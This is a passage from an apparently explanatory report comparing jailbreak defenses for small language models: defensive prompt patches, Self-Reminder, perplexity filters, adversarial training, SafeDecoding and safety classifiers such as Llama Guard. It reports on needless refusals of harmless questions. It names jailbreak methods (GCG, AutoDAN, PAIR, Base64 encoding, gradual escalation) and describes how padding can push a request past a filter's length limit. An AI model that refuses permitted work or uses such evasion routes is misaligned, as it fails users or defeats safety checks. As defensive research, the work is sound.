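The weights α and β set how much each score counts. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already refused readily, the researchers chose α = 1 and β = 10 to protect helpfulness. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which refused much less, they chose α = 10 and β = 1.

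In an invented example, candidate A is "Refuse anything that could be harmful" and candidate B is "Answer carefully and leave out anything dangerous." To keep the arithmetic short, the refusal and the good answer have two tokens each. With A, the refusal tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.81, and the answer tokens have 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.30. With B, the refusal tokens have 0.8 and 0.75, which multiply to 0.60, and the answer tokens have 0.8 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.56. The scores are the natural logarithms of these products.

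| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| S_D | ln 0.81 = −0.211 | ln 0.60 = −0.511 |
| S_H | ln 0.30 = −1.204 | ln 0.56 = −0.580 |
| S_T with α = 1, β = 10 | −0.211 − 12.04 = −12.25 | −0.511 − 5.80 = −6.31 |
| S_T with α = 10, β = 1 | −2.11 − 1.204 = −3.31 | −5.11 − 0.580 = −5.69 |

B scores higher with the Llama-2 weights, but A does with the Mistral weights. A person has to choose α and β, because the choice depends on how many honest questions one is willing to leave unanswered. An answer's length also affects the result, because each extra token multiplies its probability by another number below 1 and the formula doesn't correct for this. A long helpful answer can therefore outweigh a short refusal even when α and β are equal.

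The search for good candidates is a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best of the old ones:

1. A person writes a starting patch, and GPT-4 rewrites it several times without changing its meaning or length.
2. The program scores each version on a harmful request with its refusal and a harmless question with its answer. It keeps the top tenth unchanged and picks high scorers as parents.
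3. It gives each word the average score of the patches that contain it, and swaps some words for synonyms, guided by those scores.
4. After five rounds of word swaps, it cuts pairs of parents into segments and exchanges some of them. Occasionally GPT-4 revises a result.
5. It repeats this for up to 100 steps, then takes the surviving candidates to the next pair of examples. The patch with the best score at the end is the winner.

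Xiong and colleagues borrowed this procedure from AutoDAN, one of the attacks that Wang and colleagues used on small models. The examples came from 100 harmful requests, with refusals written by Llama-2, and 100 ordinary questions. The search requires the model's token probabilities and, in this case, a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but anyone can paste the resulting line of text into a prompt without either.

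The winning patch for Llama-2, "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question," doesn't mention safety. The Mistral patch is an instruction to begin with "I'm sorry" if the question concerns "defective components", a phrase that was presumably "harmful content" before many rounds of synonym replacement.

### The results from 2024

Xiong and colleagues tested the patches against six jailbreak methods, using prompts that the attackers had prepared against the undefended model. They measured usefulness by the win rate on AlpacaEval, which is the percentage of ordinary instructions for which a judge prefers the tested model's answer to a reference model's.

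| Defense | Llama-2-7B: average ASR | Llama-2-7B: win rate | Mistral-7B: average ASR | Mistral-7B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 81.4 | 0.985 | 90.3 |
| Robust Prompt Optimization | 0.168 | 79.2 | – | – |
| Llama-2's official safety prompt | – | – | 0.527 | 85.0 |
| Goal Prioritization | 0.100 | 34.3 | 0.222 | 56.6 |
| Self-Reminder | 0.063 | 64.8 | 0.482 | 88.8 |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | 0.038 | 83.0 | 0.020 | 75.1 |

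On Llama-2, the patch has the lowest ASR and the highest win rate, even higher than with no defense. There are several reasons to doubt that the patch adds safety without making the model less helpful, as these results suggest.

The researchers searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if they found none. (The paper states this rule backwards, evidently by mistake.) For three of the attacks, the list of phrases includes "never", "is not" and "I must", which could easily appear in a harmful answer. The Mistral patch also tells the model to say "I'm sorry", which is on the list, so an answer that apologized and then complied would count as a refusal.

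Like the judge in Nakka and colleagues' test of quantized models, this method counts gibberish as a successful attack. One of the six attacks writes the request in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. By this method's count, it succeeded 99 percent of the time against undefended Llama-2. Zhang and colleagues used a trained classifier as the judge and found that a group of attacks including Base64 succeeded against the same model 1.2 percent of the time. Most likely Llama-2 couldn't decode the requests. Leaving out Base64 lowers the average success rate against undefended Llama-2 from 0.515 to 0.42 but doesn't change the ranking of the defenses.

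The win rate of 83.0 is also the highest from three searches, each of which began with a different patch. The other two reached 74.6 and 70.7, with average ASRs of 0.043 and 0.025. The mean win rate across the three is 76.1, so a typical patch from this search makes Llama-2 somewhat less useful. It still offers a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than Self-Reminder or Goal Prioritization in the same test.

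It is also unclear why a polite request for a thorough answer should stop jailbreaks. Xiong and colleagues call the request a gentle reminder, but the explanation may be simpler. An attack such as GCG tunes its string to sit at the end of the user's message, and any sentence placed after it might spoil the effect. Position matters, because patches placed before the user's message let through 13 percent of GCG attacks on average, compared with 6 percent for patches placed after it. Testing an arbitrary polite sentence in the same position would show how much the search for the patch contributed. Attackers did better against the patch when they prepared their prompts with it in place.

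### What refusals cost in usefulness

Goal Prioritization more than halved Llama-2's win rate. It is unclear from the win rate whether the model refused harmless questions or answered them badly, though the difference may not matter much to a pupil with homework to finish.

Zhang and colleagues had measured a much smaller loss from the same prompt on the same model. In their test, Llama-2-7B's AlpacaEval score fell from 88 to 74, about the same as with Self-Reminder, and on a second set of questions it fell from 84 to 64. One possible reason for the difference is the "internal thoughts", which Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding from users. A judge who saw them might prefer an answer without them.

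Studies disagree more sharply about Robust Prompt Optimization. Zhou and colleagues reported that their suffix caused no unnecessary refusals and barely changed scores on MMLU, a four-way multiple-choice test of knowledge. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested the method in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, using 500 harmless requests worded to look harmful, such as a student asking for help with an apology after having "bombed" a test. Vicuna-13B, an older open model, answered 91 percent of these requests without the suffix and 12 percent with it. The suffix also lowered the model's MMLU score from 55 to 26 percent, about what guessing would give.

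Zhou and colleagues had found that Vicuna-13B lost only one point on MMLU. The two teams may have used different suffixes, and a search that doesn't test harmless questions can select a suffix that damages the model's answers to them. On Llama-2-7B, Obidov and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests, but the MMLU score fell from 50 to 39. Good results with one suffix may not hold for another found by the same method, so anyone who adopts a searched prompt should test that exact text on ordinary questions.

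A strong push toward refusal also doesn't guarantee protection. OpenChat, whose developers gave it little safety training, had an average ASR of 71 percent both with and without the suffix in the same retest. Zhou and colleagues think their suffix strengthens an existing tendency to refuse. If so, it would have little effect on a model that never learned to refuse.

### Instructions that depend on the request

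A fixed safety instruction doesn't change with the request, so it tends to make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Much of the newer work tries to avoid refusing the harmless ones.

Some researchers keep the safety instruction fixed but write it more carefully. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) sets two language models against each other for ten rounds. One improves its jailbreaks by comparing those that failed with those that worked. The other analyzes the successful jailbreaks, along with harmless requests that the defended model wrongly refused, and uses what it finds to write a new system prompt. To reduce false refusals, the prompt in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) instructs the model to explain the question step by step before answering.

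*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) adds a plain statement of what the user wants to the system prompt. A small separate model extracts this from the user's message, deciding word by word what to keep and discarding the role-play and flattery. If a long story about a dystopian trader contains a request for a plan to sell illegal goods, only that request is kept. The main model still receives the original message unchanged, but it now has a plain request to judge, which most recent models from large developers do fairly well.

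This could in principle improve d′ as well as c, because it makes the request clearer to the model. It also requires shipping a second model. Li and colleagues trained theirs on 221,000 examples, and a jailbreak unlike any of those might survive the trimming.

Obidov and colleagues use an artificial token instead of a written instruction. Their method takes the model's internal numbers for the request from a middle or late layer, where harmful and harmless requests differ most. A tiny neural network turns these numbers into the token, which the program inserts at the same layer. Training adjusts only this network, so that the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones usefully. On five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the average ASR fell below 1.5 percent, and the models still answered 93 to 98 percent of the harmless requests that looked harmful. A version with one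 fixed artificial token, trained on the same examples, left Vicuna's ASR at 47 percent, so most of the benefit came from adapting the token to the request.

However, nobody can paste such a defense into a system prompt, because the tiny network reads the internal numbers (activations) of one particular model, and the program that runs the model has to let the network intervene partway through the computation. *GUARD-SLM* (2026), a defense designed for small models, also relies on activations. A community can share these defenses as files for a named model, but this is much harder than emailing a sentence.

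### The cost on a small device

A defensive prompt needs hardly any memory, which is its main advantage on a phone. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of jailbreak attacks and defenses, reports that the defensive prompt Self-Reminder added about 87 tokens and 1.4 seconds to a request but no measurable memory. Meta's classifier Llama Guard took only 0.8 seconds but needed 15 gigabytes of memory.

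Length becomes a problem with the more elaborate prompts. Goal Prioritization, with its two worked examples, is nearly 300 words long, or roughly 400 tokens. That is a tenth of the space for the whole conversation in a model that accepts only 4,000 tokens, such as one version of Phi-3-mini. The "internal thoughts" also delay every answer, because the model has to write them out token by token. A program can process a fixed system prompt once and reuse the result in later conversations, but it has to process text that comes after the user's message each time. Defensive Prompt Patch works best in that position, though its patch for Llama-2 is only ten words long.

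Weak instruction following is harder to overcome, because a safety prompt protects a model only if the model follows it. Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of Vicuna, and the table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Model | No defense | Self-Reminder | Goal Prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8 | 43.7 | 35.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 64.5 | 51.6 | 20.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2 | 56.3 | 19.2 |

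The smallest model was the hardest to jailbreak without a defense but the easiest with Goal Prioritization, because the prompt removed only two-fifths of the successful attacks on it, compared with about 70 percent for the two larger models. Self-Reminder, a much less demanding prompt, removed between a sixth and a quarter of them at every model size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are both more vulnerable to jailbreaks and easier to defend, because they are better at following instructions from attackers and defenders alike.

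The same reasoning suggests that long prompts will work less well on smaller models. Some models in *Less Is More* struggled to finish a simple structured answer, and such models may not manage to write their thoughts, label them and then act on them. None of Goal Prioritization, Robust Prompt Optimization and Defensive Prompt Patch was tested on a model under 7 billion parameters, and the model on the school's server is less than half that size.

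## Does a defensive prompt still work on a different model?

A second school that runs a different small model can copy the technician's defensive prompt in a minute. But the prompt only changes what the model reads, and the second school's model may respond to it differently.

Whether a defensive prompt works on a different model probably depends most on that model's safety training. The prompt mostly makes a model more likely to refuse, so it does little for a model that never learned to refuse. The model also has to follow the instruction, and weaker models are worse at that, as tests of Goal Prioritization on three sizes of Vicuna suggested.

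The chat template determines where the defensive instruction goes. If the template has no place for a system prompt, the program running the model may add the instruction to the user's message or leave it out. Default system prompts also differ. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 a long system prompt about safety, Vicuna two sentences about helpful and polite answers, and Falcon none. Such defaults can matter as much as an added defense. Xiong and colleagues found that GCG succeeded against Llama-2 36 percent of the time with a system prompt and 55 percent without one. They left the system prompt out of their main tests, which made the undefended model look more vulnerable.

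If the model has a short context, a program that trims long conversations may cut off the defensive prompt. The wording can also tie a prompt to one model. The Self-Reminder text that Xiong and colleagues used on Llama-2 addresses the model by name, and so does one of their own patches. Robust Prompt Optimization chose its 20-token suffix for Llama-2, and a model with a different vocabulary will split the same characters into different tokens.

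### One reminder, 59 small models

Wang and colleagues tried Self-Reminder on all 59 of their small models, each with its default chat template. They put the reminder in both the system prompt and the user's message, then repeated every attack method except Crescendo, which they left out because it takes several turns.

Averaged over the models, Self-Reminder lowered the ASR by at most 16 percent for any attack method. The researchers don't specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the original rate. The effect varied greatly between model families. In the better-trained ones, which include Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma and Phi-3, between 54 and 86 percent of the original ASR remained. In the weaker families, the reminder barely changed the ASR, which rose slightly for the MobileLLaMA models.

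A reduction in that range would lower the average ASR of the first school's Llama-3.2-3B from 39 percent to between 21 and 34 percent. That is a worthwhile improvement from one sentence of text, but it doesn't make the assistant safe.

The models' answers suggest why the effect varied. Under a GCG attack, Qwen2.5-1.5B's answer began with "Sure", then described the request as malicious and changed course. H2O-Danube2-1.8B mentioned the need to be safe but gave the harmful answer anyway. Dolly and MobileLLaMA showed little sign that the reminder had affected them. A reminder therefore helps the most vulnerable models least, and a school using one of them should replace it.

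### Why the 2024 results looked better

Self-Reminder had seemed much more effective on Llama-2-7B. In Xiong and colleagues' test, it cut successful attacks to about an eighth of the undefended number, while in Wang and colleagues' test more than half remained even in the model family where it worked best. Part of the difference is because Xiong and colleagues' way of counting successes inflated the undefended rate.

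Llama-2 is also unusually ready to refuse. Mistral-7B has weaker safety training, and about half of the attacks that had succeeded against it still worked after nearly the same sentence was added. The contrast was greatest for AutoDAN, whose success rate fell from 64 percent to zero on Llama-2 but only from 97 to 88 percent on Mistral.

Xu and colleagues tested several defenses on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, using the same text for both models. The table gives the average percent ASR over their six jailbreak methods and the score on MT-Bench, which rates a model's answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 10. In-context demonstration adds one example of a refused request to the prompt. Self-Examination prompts the model to check whether its own answer is harmful and replaces the answer with a refusal if the model labels it harmful.

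| Defense | Vicuna: ASR | Vicuna: MT-Bench | Llama-2: ASR | Llama-2: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 6.70 | 10 | 6.38 |
| Self-Reminder | 57 | – | 3 | – |
| In-context demonstration | 65 | 6.81 | 0 | 3.96 |
| Self-Examination | 24 | 6.48 | 2 | 1.31 |

The same example of a refusal gave Vicuna modest protection without making it less useful, but on Llama-2 it stopped every attack and ruined many ordinary answers. Self-Examination reduced Llama-2's usefulness even more, probably because the model repeatedly classified its own harmless answers as harmful. A published claim that a prompt doesn't reduce usefulness may therefore be true only of the model its author tested it on.

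The effect of a defensive prompt also varies among models that take spoken input. According to *SpeechJBB* (2026), such a prompt modestly raised refusal rates in most of them, but its effectiveness depended on how robust the model already was and whether it could understand the speech. The prompt also made several models more cautious with harmless requests.

### Defenses that don't rely on obedience

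Wang and colleagues also tested defenses that work even if the model ignores instructions. One, a filter, measures perplexity in short windows of the prompt and blocks the prompt if any window is very improbable. It reduced the ASR of GCG, which adds a string of odd-looking text, to nearly zero. It also worked well against AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, whose long prompts contain some odd stretches. It made almost no difference to PAIR and PAP, which produce ordinary prose.

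Measuring perplexity in windows rather than over the whole prompt affects which attacks a filter stops. Xu and colleagues used a filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt, and it stopped every GCG attack on Vicuna but no AutoDAN attacks.

A perplexity filter is easier to reuse than a defensive prompt because it doesn't use the model it protects. Xu and colleagues measure perplexity with GPT-2, a small older model, so a given prompt gets the same result whichever model the filter protects. The second school would still need to check that the threshold lets through computer code, foreign words and pupils' spelling mistakes.

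Retokenization breaks the user's text into smaller tokens than usual, so that the model might receive "break" and "ing" instead of "breaking". This disrupts attacks that depend on an exact sequence of tokens. It reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 20 percent for most attack methods, although some weaker model families, such as StableLM, stayed between 20 and 60 percent.

Some of this protection comes from confusing the model. MobiLlama-1B misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. A pupil's honest question goes through the same process, and Wang and colleagues warn that the model may misunderstand it too, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

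Xu and colleagues found that retokenization sometimes raised the attack success rate, as when DeepInception's rate against Llama-2 rose from 10 to 40 percent. However, like Xiong and colleagues, they counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. When GPT-4 rated the same answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 1.18 before retokenization and 1.16 after it, so Llama-2 was probably giving more confused answers rather than more dangerous ones.

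The strongest defense that Wang and colleagues tested, R2D2, changes the model's weights. It is a form of adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model to refuse jailbreak prompts while an attack keeps producing new ones. The researchers used SimpleAdaptive as the attack and trained three weak models with 500 million to 4 billion parameters. The average attack success rate fell from 58 to 10 percent.

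The protection extended to attacks that resemble SimpleAdaptive. The success rate of SimpleAdaptive fell to zero and that of AutoDAN to nearly zero, while PAIR still succeeded 21 percent of the time and PAP 19 percent. Crescendo worked almost as well as before, so the extra training would do little to stop a pupil who coaxes the assistant gradually.

Someone could publish the retrained weights, and other schools could download them. But those weights protect only that model, so a school with a different one would have to repeat the training.

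### Five defenses on small models

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer safety prompt and four other defenses on small models. The results differ widely between models, but flaws in the experiment make it hard to tell how much the defenses contributed.

The experiments began with ten undefended models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and 94 prompt injections from Reddit, GitHub and earlier research. The four models under 2 billion parameters were vulnerable to between 31 and 71 percent of the injections. The other six, including Llama-3.2-3B, were vulnerable to none.

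Phi-3 and Mistral-7B often scored that zero by returning empty replies. Jaiswal and colleagues counted these replies as safe and attributed them to a safety mechanism inside the model, though they note that not answering is a different kind of failure. A fault in the setup, such as the wrong chat template, could also produce empty replies, and then the zero would not measure the model's safety.

They then tried 73 jailbreak prompts on six undefended models. Many runs timed out, so the table gives the success rate both as a share of all 73 prompts and as a share of the runs that finished.

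| Model | Finished runs | Successful jailbreaks | Share of all prompts | Share of finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 49 | 67% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 | 36 | 49% | 69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55 | 8 | 11% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42 | 7 | 10% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 55 | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Qwen3-4B didn't finish any runs, so its rate of zero is not a valid result. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate varies by 20 percentage points depending on which denominator is used.

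For the defended models, Jaiswal and colleagues switched to 74 longer and more elaborate prompts. They ran these on the same six models with each of five defenses:

- An input filter looks for suspicious keywords and patterns.
- A safety prompt states the rules, forbids certain categories of answer, supplies wording for refusals and tells the model that users can't override any of this.
- A vector defense compares the user's text with a database of known attacks and flags close matches in meaning.
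- Voting generates several answers and picks one that agrees with the safest consensus.
- "Self-defence" has a judge model read each answer before the user sees it.

Without a defense, one prompt jailbroke DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, eight jailbroke Qwen3-1.7B, and 36 jailbroke Llama-3.2-3B. With the safety prompt, the jailbreak rate was near zero for DeepSeek and Qwen but about 39 percent for Llama. Because the models already differed without the prompt, these rates alone don't show that it worked on two models and failed on the third.

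Llama's rate went from 49 percent without a defense to 39 percent with one, but the test prompts also changed, and nobody ran the undefended models on the 74 harder prompts. The safety prompt may therefore have helped a great deal or hardly at all against harder attacks.

In Jaiswal and colleagues' own results, some defended models had higher jailbreak rates than in the undefended test, although they write that no defended model was more vulnerable. DeepSeek's rate was about 1 percent without a defense and 13 to 15 percent with voting. Llama-3.2-1B's rate was about 10 percent both without a defense and with self-defence, and much higher with other defenses. The harder prompts could explain these increases, which is another reason not to compare the two tests.

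Self-defence had the lowest rates for every model, including zero for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. The name is misleading because the judge is a separate copy of DeepSeek-R1, not the model that wrote the answer. This makes it an output filter, much like a safety classifier. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that it could double the time an answer takes. The input filter did worst, with a rate of about 42 percent for Llama-3.2-3B.

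### Moving the exact text

The most direct test of reuse is to write or search for a prompt on one model, then use the same text on others. Zhou and colleagues used Robust Prompt Optimization to find a suffix on Llama-2-7B, then added it unchanged to the prompts of several other models. The table shows the ASR in percent before and after adding the suffix. JailbreakBench and HarmBench are two sets of harmful requests, and the handwritten jailbreaks are templates that people had shared online.

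| Model | JailbreakBench: PAIR | JailbreakBench: handwritten | HarmBench: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82 → 16 | 79 → 70 | 50 → 33 |
| Qwen | 68 → 4 | 58 → 45 | – |
| Llama-2-13B | 2 → 1 | 1 → 0 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 36 → 29 |
| GPT-4 | 50 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 34 → 31 |

The results for PAIR on JailbreakBench show that a defensive text can work on a model that was not used to find it, even one from another company. But the suffix did little to protect Vicuna against handwritten jailbreaks, which need no technical skill. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's lack of safety training may explain this.

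The suffix's effect also varied by benchmark. It removed nearly nine-tenths of PAIR's successes against GPT-4 on JailbreakBench but less than a tenth on HarmBench, which covers more kinds of harm, including copyright infringement. A suffix that works on one set of questions may fail on another, so the second school can't rely on a published percentage even if it runs the model that was tested.

Xiong and colleagues describe Defensive Prompt Patch as generalizing from Llama-2 to Mistral, but they ran a new search for Mistral and got a different defensive sentence. This shows that the search method works on both models, but not whether either sentence would work on the other model.

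Searching for a new defensive prompt for each model doesn't always help. Xiong and colleagues tested a Robust Prompt Optimization suffix that its developers had optimized on Starling-7B, a model with weak safety training. On Starling-7B, the suffix lowered the attack success rate of GCG only from 100 to 78 percent, and that of AutoDAN from 99 to 98 percent.

*AEGIS* (2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to search for a prompt that defends against prompt injection, then tests that prompt unchanged on three other closed models. The prompt caught 84 percent of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and 98 percent on Google's Gemini-2.5-flash, but only 15 percent on the weaker GPT-4.1-nano and 39 percent on the weaker Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. It therefore transferred much better to a strong model from another company than to a weaker model from the same one. Gemini-2.5-flash had already caught 62 percent with the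 starting prompt, so much of its high score came from the model.

*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) also reports that its prefix, found by search, transfers well between open and closed models. Overall, the evidence suggests that text found this way can work on other strong models that already have some tendency to refuse.

### Sharing a second model instead of a sentence

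SafeDecoding, the defense that Xu and colleagues propose, transfers in a different way. They fine-tune a copy of the model on a few dozen harmful requests with refusals, which makes it an "expert" in refusing. When a user asks something, the original and the expert both compute probabilities for the next token, and the program combines them:

P(token) = p_original + α (p_expert − p_original)

Suppose α = 3 and the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the expert gives them 0.1 and 0.8. "Sure" scores 0.7 − 1.8 = −1.1 and "Sorry" scores 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.0, so the answer begins with "Sorry". The program adjusts only the first two tokens, and the original model generates the rest, which keeps ordinary answers useful. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell by 1 percent.

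Xu and colleagues also trained one shared expert on Vicuna-7B and paired it with Vicuna, Llama-2 and Guanaco. It worked about as well as an expert made for each model. On Guanaco, for example, GCG attacks succeeded 20 percent of the time with the shared expert and 18 percent with Guanaco's own.

All three models have 7 billion parameters and descend from Meta's Llama models, so they share a vocabulary, which the formula requires because it adds two probabilities for the same token. A shared expert also takes extra memory, which a phone may not have. Like a prompt, it protects a model less if the model has had no safety training. Dolphin, an uncensored version of Llama-2, still answered 66 percent of plain harmful requests when the method was used with an expert made for Dolphin, down from 90 percent without the method.

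Very little of this evidence concerns small models. Every open model in the direct transfer tests has at least 7 billion parameters, and the makers of the closed ones don't disclose their sizes. Wang and colleagues and Jaiswal and colleagues each used one text on many models with under 5 billion parameters, but a person could have written either text in a few minutes. None of these studies transferred a prompt found by search to a model that runs comfortably on a phone.

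### How to retest a borrowed prompt

The second school therefore has to test the prompt on its own model. Suppose it adds the prompt, tries 70 harmful requests (the number that Wang and colleagues used) and finds that the model fulfills 7. The measured ASR is 10 percent, but another 70 requests of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

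[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, 0.10, n is the number of requests, 70, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The formula becomes (0.127 ± 0.075) ÷ 1.055, which gives an interval of about 5 to 19 percent. The school can't tell from this test whether the model fulfills one harmful request in twenty or nearly one in five. Even if none of the 70 requests had succeeded, the true rate could be as high as 5 percent. If 70 of 700 requests had succeeded, the interval would narrow to between 8 and 12 percent.

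The school also needs to run the same requests without the prompt. Otherwise, like Jaiswal and colleagues, it won't know whether a good result came from the prompt or the model. Suppose the model fulfills 19 of the 70 requests without the prompt and 7 with it. The separate intervals, 18 to 39 percent and 5 to 19 percent, overlap slightly, which might suggest that the improvement is uncertain.

Comparing the answers to each request with and without the prompt gives a clearer answer. The prompt might have turned 13 harmful answers into refusals and one refusal into a harmful answer. If the prompt had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur about 0.2 percent of the time. The school can be fairly confident that the prompt helped with this kind of request, but not that the remaining rate of harmful answers is exactly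 10 percent.

All of this assumes that the test requests resemble the ones an attacker would send. In Jaiswal and colleagues' test without a defense, prompts from one jailbreak collection succeeded half the time, while those from one Reddit forum never did. A school that tested only with the Reddit prompts would think almost any defense worked perfectly. Its test should include plain requests, several kinds of jailbreak and at least one conversation that escalates gradually.

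The prompt should also be tested on an equally large set of harmless questions, preferably real homework questions, including some about wars, drugs and chemistry. If the prompt makes the assistant refuse 7 of 70, the true rate of needless refusals could be anywhere from 5 to 19 percent. Pupils will meet these refusals far more often than anyone attempts a jailbreak.

Anyone who publishes a defensive prompt can make these tests easier by also publishing the exact model file, the chat template, the position of the text and both sets of questions. The second school can then repeat the result on the original model before testing its own. If the prompt works on the original model but not on the school's, the cause is probably the model and not a mistake in the setup.

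## Which safety classifiers and written policies can be shared?

The second school has to retest a borrowed defensive prompt because the prompt's effect depends on the model that reads it. A safety classifier is a separate model that gives a piece of text a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and an ordinary program acts on the label. If the classifier labels a pupil's question "unsafe", the program can send a fixed refusal without passing the question to the homework assistant. This works regardless of how well the assistant follows instructions, which chat template it uses or whether it was trained to refuse.

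Two schools with different assistants can therefore download the same classifier and get the same label for the same question. They can also share measurements of its errors if their pupils ask similar questions. But they may not benefit equally, because some models already refuse most harmful requests. Nakka and colleagues put their prompt filter, LiteLMGuard, in front of seven quantized models and tested them on 50 plain harmful requests. The filter cut the share that Phi-2 answered from 86 to 12 percent, while Llama-3.2-3B had answered only 2 percent without it. A classifier also protects only the people whose software runs it, since anyone who has the model's weights can switch the classifier off.

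Most classifiers have a fixed policy. Their developers collect thousands of examples labeled according to a set of rules, and the classifier learns to reproduce the labels. Other classifiers take a written policy as input with each text, so a deployer can change the rules by editing the policy.

### Llama Guard and the problem of judging itself

Meta's Llama Guard is one of the most widely used classifiers with a fixed policy. It is a Llama model that Meta fine-tuned to check text against a list of risk categories, and it can label both user prompts and model answers.

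Wang and colleagues used the small classifier Llama Guard 3-1B to check the prompts sent to their 59 small models. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) to about half for most attack methods, but by only 2 percent for SimpleAdaptive. They suggest that deceptive material in the SimpleAdaptive prompts caused the classifier to misclassify them. SimpleAdaptive was also the most effective attack on the school's Llama-3.2-3B, so the filter would probably do little to stop an attacker who chose it.

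The perplexity filter in the same study did work well against SimpleAdaptive. A school might therefore want to run both filters, although Wang and colleagues tested each one alone.

Yi and colleagues reported a far better result with the larger Llama-Guard-3-8B, which they used to filter prompts for four small models. The filter cut the success rate of GCG attacks from between 20 and 80 percent to zero, and that of DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction, from between 30 and 76 percent to at most 2 percent.

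However, they used the same classifier to judge whether an attack had succeeded. If Llama Guard is bad at recognizing one kind of fraud, it may let a question through and then label the harmful answer safe, so the successful attack isn't counted. The true ASR was probably higher than the near-zero figure, though we can't tell from the study by how much. Part of the difference from Wang and colleagues' result may be real, because an 8-billion-parameter classifier should understand disguised requests better than one with 1 billion. But the 8-billion-parameter classifier is larger than any of the models it was protecting, and few phones could run it.

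### Filters small enough for a phone

LiteLMGuard is much smaller, with about 15 million parameters that take up 30 megabytes at 16 bits each. To make the training data, Nakka and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 20 questions it could answer and 20 it couldn't in each of 61 categories of harm. The filter's policy is therefore GPT-4o's description of what it would refuse. The researchers fine-tuned several small text classifiers on these 2,440 questions and kept the most accurate, ELECTRA.

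On three Android phones, the filter took about 135 milliseconds per prompt, a delay few users would notice. On average, it prevented over 87 percent of the unsafe answers that the seven models gave without it, across plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak.

Nakka and colleagues also compared it with larger classifiers that run on servers. The table shows the percentage of 120 harmful requests that each classifier blocked, first when asked plainly and then when disguised with DeepInception or AutoDAN.

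| Classifier | Plain request | DeepInception | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 93 | 78 | 45 |
| Llama Guard | 83 | 26 | 23 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 94 | 1 | 58 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96 | 87 | 77 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| LiteLMGuard | 97 | 100 | 84 |

Every request in this comparison was harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100 throughout. ShieldGemma may have scored perfectly on the disguised requests because it detected the harm in them, or because it blocks any long role-play. In a separate test that included harmless questions, LiteLMGuard misclassified less than 3 percent of the harmful questions and less than 3 percent of the harmless ones. However, GPT-4o also wrote the questions in that test, and pupils write differently.

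*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents two open prompt classifiers, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, whose developers paid more attention to false alarms. They began with 46 written policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. A filter that learns only vocabulary will block a history student's question about chemical weapons, so for every harmful subcategory they generated harmful prompts and harmless counterparts on the same topic in similar words. To tell them apart, the classifier had to learn the difference in intent.

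Across seven public test sets, the smaller HaloGuard missed 9.5 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of harmless ones. It had the best average score of the open classifiers compared, including one with 27 billion parameters. Its developers reviewed the remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses were labeling mistakes in the test sets. This is plausible, but they were assessing their own product.

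HaloGuard was developed from a written policy, but it doesn't take one as input when it runs. A school can raise or lower the threshold for a category, but it would have to make new examples and retrain the model to change what the category covers. The smaller model originally took 8 hours to train on two data-center graphics processors.

NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small* is a classifier with about 140 million parameters and a license that permits almost any use. NeuralTrust designed it to detect attempts to manipulate the model, such as an instruction to ignore the system prompt. It isn't meant to detect harmful content in general, or instructions hidden in a web page or document. If it were a school's only filter, a pupil who asked plainly how to hurt someone might get past it.

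Small filters are also limited in how much text they can read. Prompt Guard reads at most 512 tokens, roughly a page, so an attacker can put harmless filler in front of a harmful request to push it past the limit. *HaloGuard 1.0* addresses this by cutting a long text into overlapping windows, checking each one and flagging the whole text if any window looks unsafe. However, checking more windows makes the filter more likely to flag a harmless text. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent, of harmless essays that fill ten windows.

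### Looking beyond the prompt

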